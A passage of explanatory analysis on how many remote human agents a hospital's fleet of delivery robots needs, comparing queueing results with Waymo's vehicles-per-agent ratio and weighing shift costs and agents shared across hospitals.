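|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 62.5% | 150 seconds | 38% |
| 2 | 25 | 15% | 10 seconds | 2.4% |
| 3 | 17 | 2.7% | 1 second | 0.1% |

Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per agent would give this hospital roughly one agent, and more than a third of requests would miss the two-minute limit. Two agents would meet the limit nearly every time, although each would be busy only 31% of the time. Small fleets therefore can't copy robotaxi ratios, even if their robots request help less often.

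Two agents also can't respond quickly to every robot when many requests arrive together. If a lift breaks down and ten robots request help at once, the last two wait about six minutes for an agent. They move to their waiting bays at the five-minute limit, which keeps the corridor clear, but their deliveries are late.

Staffing two desks day and night takes about ten employees on May Mobility's shift pattern, or one for every five robots. That could easily cost more than the robots save. The hospital could instead run the service only during the day, or have one dedicated agent and train the porters' desk to answer when that agent is busy.

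A supplier that serves many hospitals could use fewer agents by sharing them. Twenty hospitals with 50 robots each have a combined load of 12.5, and 16 shared agents would keep the average wait to about seven seconds. Giving each hospital its own two agents would take 40. The shared agents wouldn't know the layout and habits of every ward, but the nurse would still decide whether a robot may go through a closed door.
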